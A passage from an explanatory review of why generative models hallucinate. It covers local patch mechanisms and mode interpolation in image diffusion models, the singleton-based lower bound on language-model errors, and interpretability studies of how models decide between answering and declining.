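Many image models also contain attention layers, which let distant parts of the picture influence each other directly. For one such network, the theory's median r² fell to 0.77. The ideal score function, which only copies training images, reached 0.48 on the same images, so a picture with roughly the right light and dark areas can get a moderate r². In the largest group of cases, the network's output resembled the mosaic but showed a more coherent object, often separated from a smoother background. Attention seems to help coordinate the parts of the picture,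 but Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative theory of how.

### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, dispute where locality comes from. They point out that transformers, networks built on attention, also generate new pictures even though their design doesn't restrict them to a local window. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, a transformer and a convolutional network both relied mainly on nearby pixels, in similar patterns.

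Their explanation is that nearby pixels are the most useful for removing noise because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours. To show this, they used the best possible linear filter, which predicts each pixel as a fixed weighted sum of the noisy pixels. The filter's weights come entirely from correlations in the training images, and these weights also concentrate on nearby pixels. In a collection of centred faces, where the two eyes tend to match, a trained network also used pixels far from the one it was denoising.

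In the most direct test, Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W to every CIFAR10 image, choosing its colour at random each time. This correlated even distant pixels within the W. A convolutional network trained on the altered images then relied on a W-shaped set of pixels. Its architecture had not changed, so the data must have caused the new pattern.

They also replaced the square windows in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with regions calculated from the training data, dropped equivariance, and tested how well several methods predict a trained network's output. These are average r² values:

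| Method | CIFAR10 | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal score | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Linear filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same network, retrained | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula does far worse on photographs and digits here than in their own tests, and a simple linear filter does better. The two studies used different networks and summarised the results differently, which may explain part of the gap, but convolutional image models clearly don't reach a median of 0.94 in general. The new formula also leaves a lot unexplained, since a copy of the network retrained from a different random start predicts the original's output much better.

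Data statistics cannot be the full explanation either. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of one convolutional network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started each from the same noise. The versions differed in part in their number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network and so widen the area that each output pixel depends on. The standard version, with three pooling layers, produced new and fairly realistic faces. With four, the network mostly copied its training images, and with two, the faces were badly distorted. Reducing the number of channels, which limits how much the network can represent at each position, made the faces blurry even though each output pixel still depended on an area of the same size.

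The two findings are compatible. The data determines which pixels are worth using, and the architecture determines whether the network can use them and how closely it can approach the ideal score. Levine and Weiss conclude that a network produces good new pictures only if its limits suit the kind of image it generates. The same limit may therefore work for textures but not for hands.

The theory is also harder to apply outside ordinary images. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends it to data made of separate symbols, but finds that locality and equivariance are not enough to explain masked diffusion, in which a model fills in hidden symbols.

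### When a model draws more objects than it has seen

Locality can also help a model generate the right number of objects. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, together with the positions where the objects should appear. She then asked for more objects than any training scene contained. Each model succeeded at least some of the time up to the number of objects shown in the table.

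| How the model received the positions | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 7 | 10 |
| List of every object's position | 3 | 6 |
| Grid marking one random object | 2 | 3 |
| Grid marking one random object, locality built in | 9 | 10 |

In the model that reached seven objects, the score near a requested position depended mostly on the instruction for that position. In the models that failed, it depended on instructions for other positions or hardly responded to any. Bradley then rebuilt a failing model so that each region could use only nearby pixels and nearby instructions. With the same training data, its limit rose from two objects to nine, which is good evidence that locality caused the improvement.

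A model can generate a scene of seven separate objects by solving seven small problems it has already learned to solve, if something specifies what belongs in each region. In Bradley's experiment, the requested positions did this. Nothing equivalent specified which regions of a pair of trousers should contain a leg, so generating each region locally produced the wrong number of legs.

Ordinary text prompts rarely supply such a plan. When Bradley asked SDXL, an open text-to-image model from 2023, for a horse with a dog to its left and a cat to its right, the model rarely placed all three correctly. Each word influenced different parts of the picture almost equally, so "left" didn't affect the left side more than the rest. Uneven training data may add to the problem. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that some spatial relations are much more common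 than others in the captions of LAION-2B, a widely used training collection.

Text-to-image models do better with some other combinations. Bradley also tested a model with known training data, and it could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick even though no training image showed one. In SDXL, concepts of different kinds, such as animals and art styles, had more distinct representations than concepts of the same kind. This may help the model combine different kinds of concepts without mixing them up, but Bradley presents the evidence as only suggestive.

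### Blends between training examples

An earlier explanation attributes image hallucinations to neural networks' tendency to smooth over abrupt changes. In the one-pixel example, the ideal prediction changes more abruptly as the noise disappears, until a value just below zero must become black and a value just above zero must become white. Neural networks tend to learn a more gradual change, so a pixel near zero can end up grey, a colour that no training image contains. Aithal, Maini and colleagues call this mode interpolation in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), where a mode is a cluster of similar training examples.

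Researchers first trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among 100 million numbers the model generated, some fell between the clusters. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so the training distribution would practically never produce it. Such values became rarer with more training data and more generation steps. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 also made them much rarer between the second and third clusters. In a two-dimensional version with 25 clusters, the in-between points appeared only between clusters that were nearest neighbours.

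Between the clusters, the learned score was indeed a smoothed version of the true score. When Aithal and colleagues generated numbers with the true score instead, the in-between values disappeared. The explanation is therefore very well established for this simple case.

Their next dataset, Simple Shapes, consisted of black-and-white images with three columns. A triangle could appear in the first, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third, each with a probability of one half. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did. Averaging two training images would produce faint, overlapping shapes, but these generated images showed two complete squares. Aithal and colleagues therefore argue that the blending happens in the network's internal representation. They support this with a two-dimensional map of that representation, where images with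 two squares lie between images with a square at the top and images with one at the bottom.

An image model trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background produced some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. This result casts doubt on the idea that such errors arise only because hands in ordinary photographs are small or partly hidden. It is much weaker evidence for mode interpolation, because many other mechanisms could also add a finger.

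### A warning sign during generation

Aithal and colleagues also found a way to detect many of these errors. At every step, the network predicts the finished image. This prediction usually settles for valid outputs but keeps changing for hallucinations. Their detector measures how much the prediction varies over a chosen range of steps and rejects outputs whose variation exceeds a threshold.

| Dataset | Hallucinations removed | Valid outputs kept |
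|---|---|---|
| Three clusters of numbers | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

On average, the detector removed over 95% of hallucinations in the synthetic data and kept 96% of valid outputs. Its usefulness depends on how common the errors are. If 50 of 1,000 Simple Shapes images (5%) are hallucinations, the detector rejects about 48 of them, along with about 48 good images. Among the hand images, which the researchers labelled themselves, 40 out of 128 had the wrong number of fingers. Filtering would leave about 8 bad images among 79, cutting the error rate from 31% to about 10%.

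The method needs access to the generation process, but a viewer sees only the finished picture. A six-fingered hand can look as sharp as a normal one, so it is a confident error even when the network's predictions were unstable during generation.

Filtering also helps when developers train new models on generated images. When Aithal and colleagues trained each new model on the previous model's output, the share of hallucinations grew with each generation. Removing suspicious images before each round slowed the increase.

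### Smoothing or separate patches

In both accounts, a network departs from the ideal score, and this departure produces both new images and hallucinations. The accounts differ on how the network departs. A network that learned an overly smooth score from the black image and the white one would produce grey pictures, while one that learned a local score would produce patchworks of pure black and pure white. A real network can do both, since it can have a limited window and smooth over abrupt changes.

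The mosaic theory has better evidence as an explanation for wrong numbers of limbs, because it reproduced particular faulty garments from the same noise. Aithal and colleagues' evidence is less specific. They showed that extra fingers occur and that an unstable prediction often accompanies them. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) later complicated their account, reporting that increasing the generation steps from 25 to 100 helped on simple synthetic images but often failed to reduce finger errors.

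The timing of these errors is unsettled too. Kamb and Ganguli blame the small windows near the end of generation. On Simple Shapes, however, Aithal and colleagues measured instability between steps 850 and 700, counting down from 1,000, because the image had largely stabilised by step 700. *RODS* (2025), which proposes another detector, found that faulty images often went wrong midway through generation. These stages cannot be matched exactly because the networks and noise schedules differ, but no single late mistake seems to explain every case.

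Blending is not always an error. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that users may want attributes that fall between those of the training examples. A face halfway between two training faces can look realistic, but blending two positions of the same five-fingered hand may produce a hand with seven fingers.

### Errors in current image generators

The best generators now make fewer obvious mistakes. Rebules (2026), in *Best AI Image Models 2026*, reports that broken anatomy, garbled text and wrong numbers of objects are becoming less common in the leading models, based on tests in which 13 production professionals compared models including GPT Image 2 and FLUX.2. The tests came from Everypixel, which sells image generation, but the journalist Vargas (2026), in *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, reached a similar view after trying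 models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

More systematic tests still find many errors. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) recorded 9 wrong counts, 12 geometry faults and 16 cases of garbled text for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, and 8, 16 and 19 respectively for FLUX.2. These were the study's two leading models. In *NumBench* (2026), a counting test of nine systems, models fell further short of the requested number as the space became crowded, but an orderly layout reduced the shortfall. The effect of layout fits Bradley's finding that positions help, although crowding and a lack of coordination are separate problems.

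People and hands remain especially difficult. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 participants looked for defects in 600 images from Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. Most participants found no defect in 154 of the images, and only 18 of those showed people or hands. Casual viewers would probably notice fewer defects. Extra training can help. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) trained a model to prefer correct bodies over deliberately damaged versions, which substantially reduced anatomical errors on new prompts.

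These tests show that the errors persist, but not what causes them. The experiments on patches and blending used small models, while commercial systems are much larger, use attention and may combine several methods of generation. Locality is still a plausible part of the explanation for errors in commercial systems, particularly when a prompt specifies the number of objects but not their positions.

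Automated checks can miss even visible defects. *TerraVis* (2026) reports that a checker built on models that interpret images gave a perfect score to a FLUX.2 picture of children with distorted hands and arms. All three human raters gave the picture the lowest score.

People easily spot a malformed hand because they know what hands look like, but false details are harder to notice when a model restores a blurred image of something unfamiliar. In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) show that a network restoring astronomical images added plausible structures that were absent from the true images. They also found that models with similar overall accuracy can add different amounts of false detail, so the most accurate model may not add the least.

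## Why rare facts produce errors even when the training data is flawless

A blurred image of an unfamiliar galaxy lacks the information needed to restore it, so the network fills in plausible detail. Language models have a similar problem with facts that were missing from their training data. False statements on the internet cause some errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove a minimum error rate for models that fit their training data well, even when that data contains no mistakes.

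### Generating an answer and checking one

The proof covers only plausible outputs, not gibberish, and divides them into valid outputs and errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The error rate is the total probability the model assigns to errors.

No proof can show that every model has a high error rate, because some simple models never make errors. One could always answer "I don't know", and another could repeat random sentences from its flawless training data. Kalai and colleagues therefore needed a result that accounts for how closely a model imitates its data. They found it by comparing generation with an easier task they call "is it valid?".

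In this task, a classifier labels each output it receives as valid or as an error. Half of the outputs come from the same source as the training data, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, each with the same probability. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts an output if its own probability of generating that output is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem links the two tasks:

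error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of outputs that the classifier labels wrongly. |V| is the number of valid outputs, which is usually much smaller than |E|. For example, a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the calibration gap, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the outputs it accepts and their share of real text. If those outputs make up 60% of real text but the model generates them 70% of the time, δ is 0.1.

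Suppose the only question is one person's birthday, and the training source always gives the right date. There are 364 errors and two valid outputs, the right date and "I don't know". The formula then gives these results for four imaginary models:

| Model's behaviour | Misclassification rate | Calibration gap | Minimum error rate from the formula | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any of the 365 dates at random | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
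| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 50.1% | 1 | none | 100% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | none | 0% |

The formula predicts the first model's error rate almost exactly. The last two models have the same calibration gap, but one is always wrong and the other never is. The formula therefore gives little information about a model that departs far from its data, since such a model could be much better or much worse than a calibrated one.

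The proof treats accepted and rejected outputs separately. Each error that the model wrongly accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, because errors make up half the test and are all equally likely. The model accepts an error when its probability of generating that error is above 1/|E|, so each accepted error adds more than twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

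The remaining mistakes are valid outputs that the model wrongly rejects. Suppose these make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model must also put about 30% of its probability on outputs it rejects. Each rejected output has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together have at most |V|/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore go to errors.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small, as it does other calibration gaps. If we multiply the probabilities of all accepted outputs by a common factor and rescale all probabilities to sum to one, the training penalty initially changes at a rate of exactly δ as the factor moves away from 1. So whenever δ isn't zero, a small adjustment to the factor can lower the penalty.

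### Estimating how much is missing

Predicting an error rate also requires knowing how often a model will misclassify outputs. No rule gives a person's birthday or the city where an obscure society first met, so for facts like these the misclassification rate depends on how often people will ask about facts that the training data left out.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often facts missing from a collection will come up, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If you remove one document from the collection at random, its fact will be absent from the rest exactly when it is a singleton, meaning a fact that appears in only one document. If 20% of the documents contain singletons, there is therefore about a 20% chance that the next document from the same source will state a fact that the collection lacks. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

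Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to arbitrary facts. In their model, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and the training text either gives that answer or abstains. If N is the number of training samples and s is the number of singletons divided by N, then any training method will, with a probability of at least 99%, produce a model for which

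error rate ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term with N allows for an unlucky sample. For birthdays with 20% singletons, 100 million training samples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18.0%.

| Training samples | Minimum error rate | Error rate that some calibrated model can achieve |
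|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% or less |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% or less |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% or less |

The singleton share is 20% in every row, but the minimum rises with N because the estimate becomes more reliable. The last column comes from a second part of the theorem, which describes a model that memorises every answer in its data. On questions its data doesn't answer, the model abstains as often as the source does and picks an answer at random the rest of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate.

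This ideal model makes no mistakes on the singletons, because it has memorised them. All its errors concern facts it never saw, and the singletons only indicate how common such facts are. A real model may also fail to learn a fact from a single mention, which adds more errors.

The key step in the proof is that training cannot depend on an answer that the data does not contain. We can therefore treat the correct answers to unseen questions as if they were chosen after training. On those questions, the model will on average misclassify half of the test outputs, whatever it has learned. This error equals half the missing mass, which is the probability that a question is unseen, so doubling it gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

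The common summary that 20% singletons lead to 20% errors is easy to misread, because s is a share of training samples, not people. If a dataset mentions five people once each and five others 19 times each, half the people are singletons but s is only 5%. The theorem also assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training data. Users who mostly ask about obscure people would see more errors.

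Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not remove these errors. A model that imitates such data learns how often to abstain on each question, but it still has to guess when it answers a question that was not in the data.

### Birthdays, capitals and book references

Most country capitals appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem gives no useful minimum error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong. Many birthdays, however, appear only in a single obituary, and facts about a town meeting may appear only in its records.

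The theory began with Kalai and Vempala (2023). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but if a model uses the same predictions to write whole posts of this kind, nearly all of them will be false. Kalai and Vempala contrast such arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule. Their original theorem did not cover prompts or abstentions, which the later version added.

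References to books and articles fit this pattern less well. Authors list their publications on websites and CVs, and other works cite them, so few should be singletons, yet models became notorious for inventing references. This does not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but something else must cause many of these errors.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store titles. Kalai and Vempala also point to limited capacity, since a model's parameters have to hold a great deal besides bibliographies. The general theorem covers this case, because a type of model that cannot represent the right distinctions will misclassify many outputs however much data it has. OpenAI gives the example of counting the D's in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly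 counted one.

Poor storage is a plausible explanation for false references, but these papers do not test it directly. It also risks becoming a label for any error that singletons do not predict. A useful test would be to let the model consult a database of references built only from its training data. This should prevent errors caused by poor storage, but it could not supply a reference missing from the data. Kalai and Vempala recommend such databases for this reason.

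### Testing the link with singletons

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theory permits a false-statement rate below 100% here because calibration also worsened as the number of singletons increased.

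Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. Data with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. In one experiment, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times towards the end of training. This made the model T5-Small overconfident about those people and cut its hallucination rate by roughly 40%, even though the singleton rate of the original data stayed the same. The result challenges the common practice of removing duplicates from training data.

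Repeating training examples is probably not a general remedy, however. Repeating them late in training increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8–10%. In T5-Small, hallucinations fell in text that the model generated freely, but its answers to direct questions about people became no more accurate, whereas they kept improving under ordinary training. The model probably hallucinated less because it wrote more often about facts it had learned well, which does little to help someone asking about a rare one.

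The experiments support the link between singletons and errors, but they used simple facts and small models, and the journal's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala themselves. Nobody has measured the singleton rate of every kind of fact in a commercial model's training data, so the theorem cannot yet predict such a model's error rate.

### Which models escape

The theorem constrains only models that stay close to their training distribution, as pretrained models tend to. OpenAI describes a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can make a language model somewhat more like this system, although common benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and Vempala also state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable.

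A model that declines to guess birthdays is poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because the obituaries it learned from do give them. This kind of miscalibration is not a defect in an assistant. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that hallucination is itself a form of miscalibration, but it uses the word to mean a mismatch between confidence and reality. The two claims are compatible, because a model that is calibrated as a generator can still state its guesses too confidently.

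A model can give up calibration and still hallucinate, as the model that always gives the same wrong date shows. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identify a more basic condition for hallucination, which they call innovation: the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, they prove that any model that innovates at all will almost certainly hallucinate. False statements far outnumber true ones, so if the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them will be false. If it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for choosing the true ones.

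This depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it doesn't rule out reliable recombination altogether. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but clearly wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can get a new sum right.

### Discoveries among the missing facts

Scientific discoveries are also missing from the training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) therefore drop the assumption that all candidates are equally likely and add a group that the known facts make plausible but don't prove or rule out. If each candidate in this group has a 20% to 50% chance of being true, a model that generates them will produce, on average, between 0.25 and 1 discovery for every false candidate. Better evidence improves this ratio but also makes the discoveries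 less surprising.

The researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They tested whether the models could find materials that entered a public database only after the training data was complete. Both models found more of these materials as the share of singletons, combinations of elements that appeared in only one training example, rose from 0% to 100% in the training data. This measure is broader than a count of single facts. The increase persisted when the researchers kept the number of different combinations fixed, so greater variety is an unlikely explanation.

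In another test, on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, gpt-oss-20b produced more discoveries and more hallucinations as singletons increased. Some of these "hallucinations" may have been good materials, since only an exact match with the recorded material counted as a discovery. Repeating the training data three or five times removed the benefit of singletons, and where singletons were most common, it led to fewer discoveries than a single pass. Methods that keep a model close to familiar facts may therefore suppress some of its useful new ideas.

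### Being right or covering everything

Another branch of theory concerns whether a model can avoid errors without restricting itself to a narrow set of safe outputs. Suppose the valid outputs are either all whole numbers or all except one, and a program receives valid examples one at a time. After 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, it cannot determine whether 4 is invalid or has not come up yet. It can still eventually avoid errors by always writing a number larger than any it has received or written. Once it has passed the invalid number, if there is one, it will make no more mistakes.

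Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that something similar is possible for any list of candidate "languages", where a language is an infinite set of valid strings. The list may be infinite, and the program may never identify the right language. But it may leave out many valid strings, just as the cautious program above leaves out 4 even when 4 is valid.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that this sacrifice is usually unavoidable. For most collections of languages, no program that writes one token at a time can learn from valid examples alone to produce every valid string and no invalid ones. Adding examples of errors solves the problem in principle. In the number game, being told that 4 is invalid would settle the matter. The paper suggests that feedback in post-training may help for the same reason.

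The result is less restrictive than it sounds, because it applies only when a program must cover the whole language and even one false string of tiny probability counts as a failure. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, report Kleinberg and Wei's more encouraging result that, for any list of languages, a program can eventually stop making errors and still cover half of the correct language. No program can guarantee more than half, because strings it has already received as examples do not count as its own. Panigrahi and colleagues also construct collections of languages that are too large to list and that a program can handle only if it is allowed to keep making errors at a certain rate. None of these results can be used to predict how often a real chatbot will be wrong, since the program may need an enormous number of examples before its errors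 stop.

### The argument from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Xu and colleagues, contains the proof Cossio reports that every computable model must hallucinate. The proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. An extension makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions instead of just one, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from this that hallucination is pervasive.

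Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare, so that conclusion does not follow. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly any user would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept and strengthen the diagonal argument, but also prove that the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes with enough good data and a suitable training method.

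The correct answers in the diagonal argument are also artificial, since they are constructed only to contradict a particular model. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the more concrete example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate, where a refusal again counts as a failure. Such puzzles have little to do with false birthdays or invented references.

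Suzuki and colleagues' result is reassuring mainly in principle. They assume nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, so "enough" data may have to cover almost everything users are likely to ask. This is hard to achieve for arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a roughly constant fraction of the distinct items appears only once, however large the collection becomes. More data therefore keeps adding new rare facts, even if they make up a shrinking share of the text.

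## How a model decides whether it knows the answer

A model that lacks a fact can avoid an error by declining to answer. Assistants learn to do this mostly in post-training, but they do it inconsistently. The same model may decline a question about one obscure person and invent an answer about another. Researchers have traced part of what happens inside a model in each case.

### Features and interventions

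A single number in a language model's internal state seldom has one clear meaning, so researchers train a second network to rewrite the state as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. If a feature is active mostly in text about basketball, researchers label it "basketball", though the label is only their interpretation of the examples.

A feature that is active whenever the model declines might cause the refusal or merely accompany it. To find out which, researchers change the model's internal state while it runs:

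new state = old state + α × direction of the feature

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If adjusting the feature changes the answer, and random changes of the same size do not, the feature has a causal effect. But a very large α can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so results from a small α are more convincing.

### Declining as the default

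In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied such methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and traced which features activated or suppressed which others as it produced an answer.

The researchers' main example is Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't recognise. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without any chat formatting, the model continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

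The researchers traced how the model produced the first word of the apology. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology. These features got much of their activation from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the push towards an apology.

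For Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group and so prevented the apology. The features for sport then determined the answer.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening the same features in the Jordan question sometimes made it answer with words such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

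### A familiar name with a missing fact

The same circuit can explain some errors. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model declined to name one.

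For the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan example were active, though more weakly. They partly suppressed the "can't answer" features, even though the model apparently could not recall a paper by him. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough, the model declined to answer. Strengthening these features for the Batson question made the model invent an answer.

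A model therefore seems to invent a reference only if it can't produce the right title and answers anyway. The title may be missing because the model stores titles poorly, as Kalai and colleagues suspect, and the model may answer anyway because the author's name is familiar.

This is good causal evidence about one error, but it can't show how many errors arise the same way. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from that quarter. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why information moves from one part of the prompt to another.

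### Recognising names in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then scored every feature:

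separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature active on 95% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.90. The best features worked across all four kinds of entity and lay in the middle layers. One was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of them, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, so there is weaker evidence here than in Claude for a switch that turns refusals off. The changes used to strengthen features were also about twice as large as the model's entire internal state, although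 the researchers tested random features at the same strength as a control. Effects in the two larger models were similar but smaller.

These features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads, components that move information between token positions, copy attributes such as a player's birthplace from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names, so activating this feature by mistake could make it harder for a model to retrieve a fact it has learned.

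Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before post-training, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to refusal.

### Models that answer by default

Not every model declines by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. It declined only questions about things more recent than its training data. When asked about older facts it had not learned, such as who won the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor, it gave a wrong answer.

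Kazei found a direction in the model's final layers that separated refusals from wrong answers, and pushed the model's internal state along it once, just before the first word. The table shows the results for 30 questions of each kind. Both pushes were smaller than the internal state, and random pushes of similar size didn't produce the effects in the table.

| Original response and result measured | Push towards answering | No push | Push towards declining |
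|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer: now declines | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal: now gives a wrong answer | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer: still correct | 100% | 100% | 57% |

When pushed towards declining, the model began 97% of the wrong answers with typical refusal wording, such as "As of", but it usually went on to answer. Forcing it to start with those words worked about as well. The direction therefore controls how the reply opens more than whether the model completes a refusal. Pushing the other way hardly ever turned a refusal into a correct answer, which suggests the model was right to decline.

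A search through 32,768 features found none that marked wrong answers in general, although those features captured only about half of the variation in the model's internal states. Kazei concludes that when Qwen3-1.7B gives a wrong answer, it is answering in its normal way but without the fact. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, something has to suppress a refusal before the model can give a wrong answer.

Llama 3.2 3B declined 475 of the 487 recent questions it didn't get right, whereas Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of 393. Post-training is a plausible reason for the difference. According to Kazei, Llama's developers generated refusals for questions the model got confidently wrong and trained the model on them. The published description of Qwen3's training mentions no such stage. However, the models differ in many other ways, and this comparison didn't include the same model trained with and without the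 refusals.

### Familiarity is not knowledge

Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by how many facts the models could recall, so a feature for known names might respond to familiarity, knowledge or both. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and knowledge separately in a family of Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The prompts asked about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, and about similar groups of cities, writers and musicians.

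A simple classifier using the model's internal state from before the answer began could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random famous name higher than a random invented one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models also distinguished famous names from obscure real ones, so the signal did not depend on invented names looking odd.

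The models' knowledge lagged far behind. The smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19. When only the key facts had to be correct, the counts rose to 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models often identified an athlete correctly but then invented achievements, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

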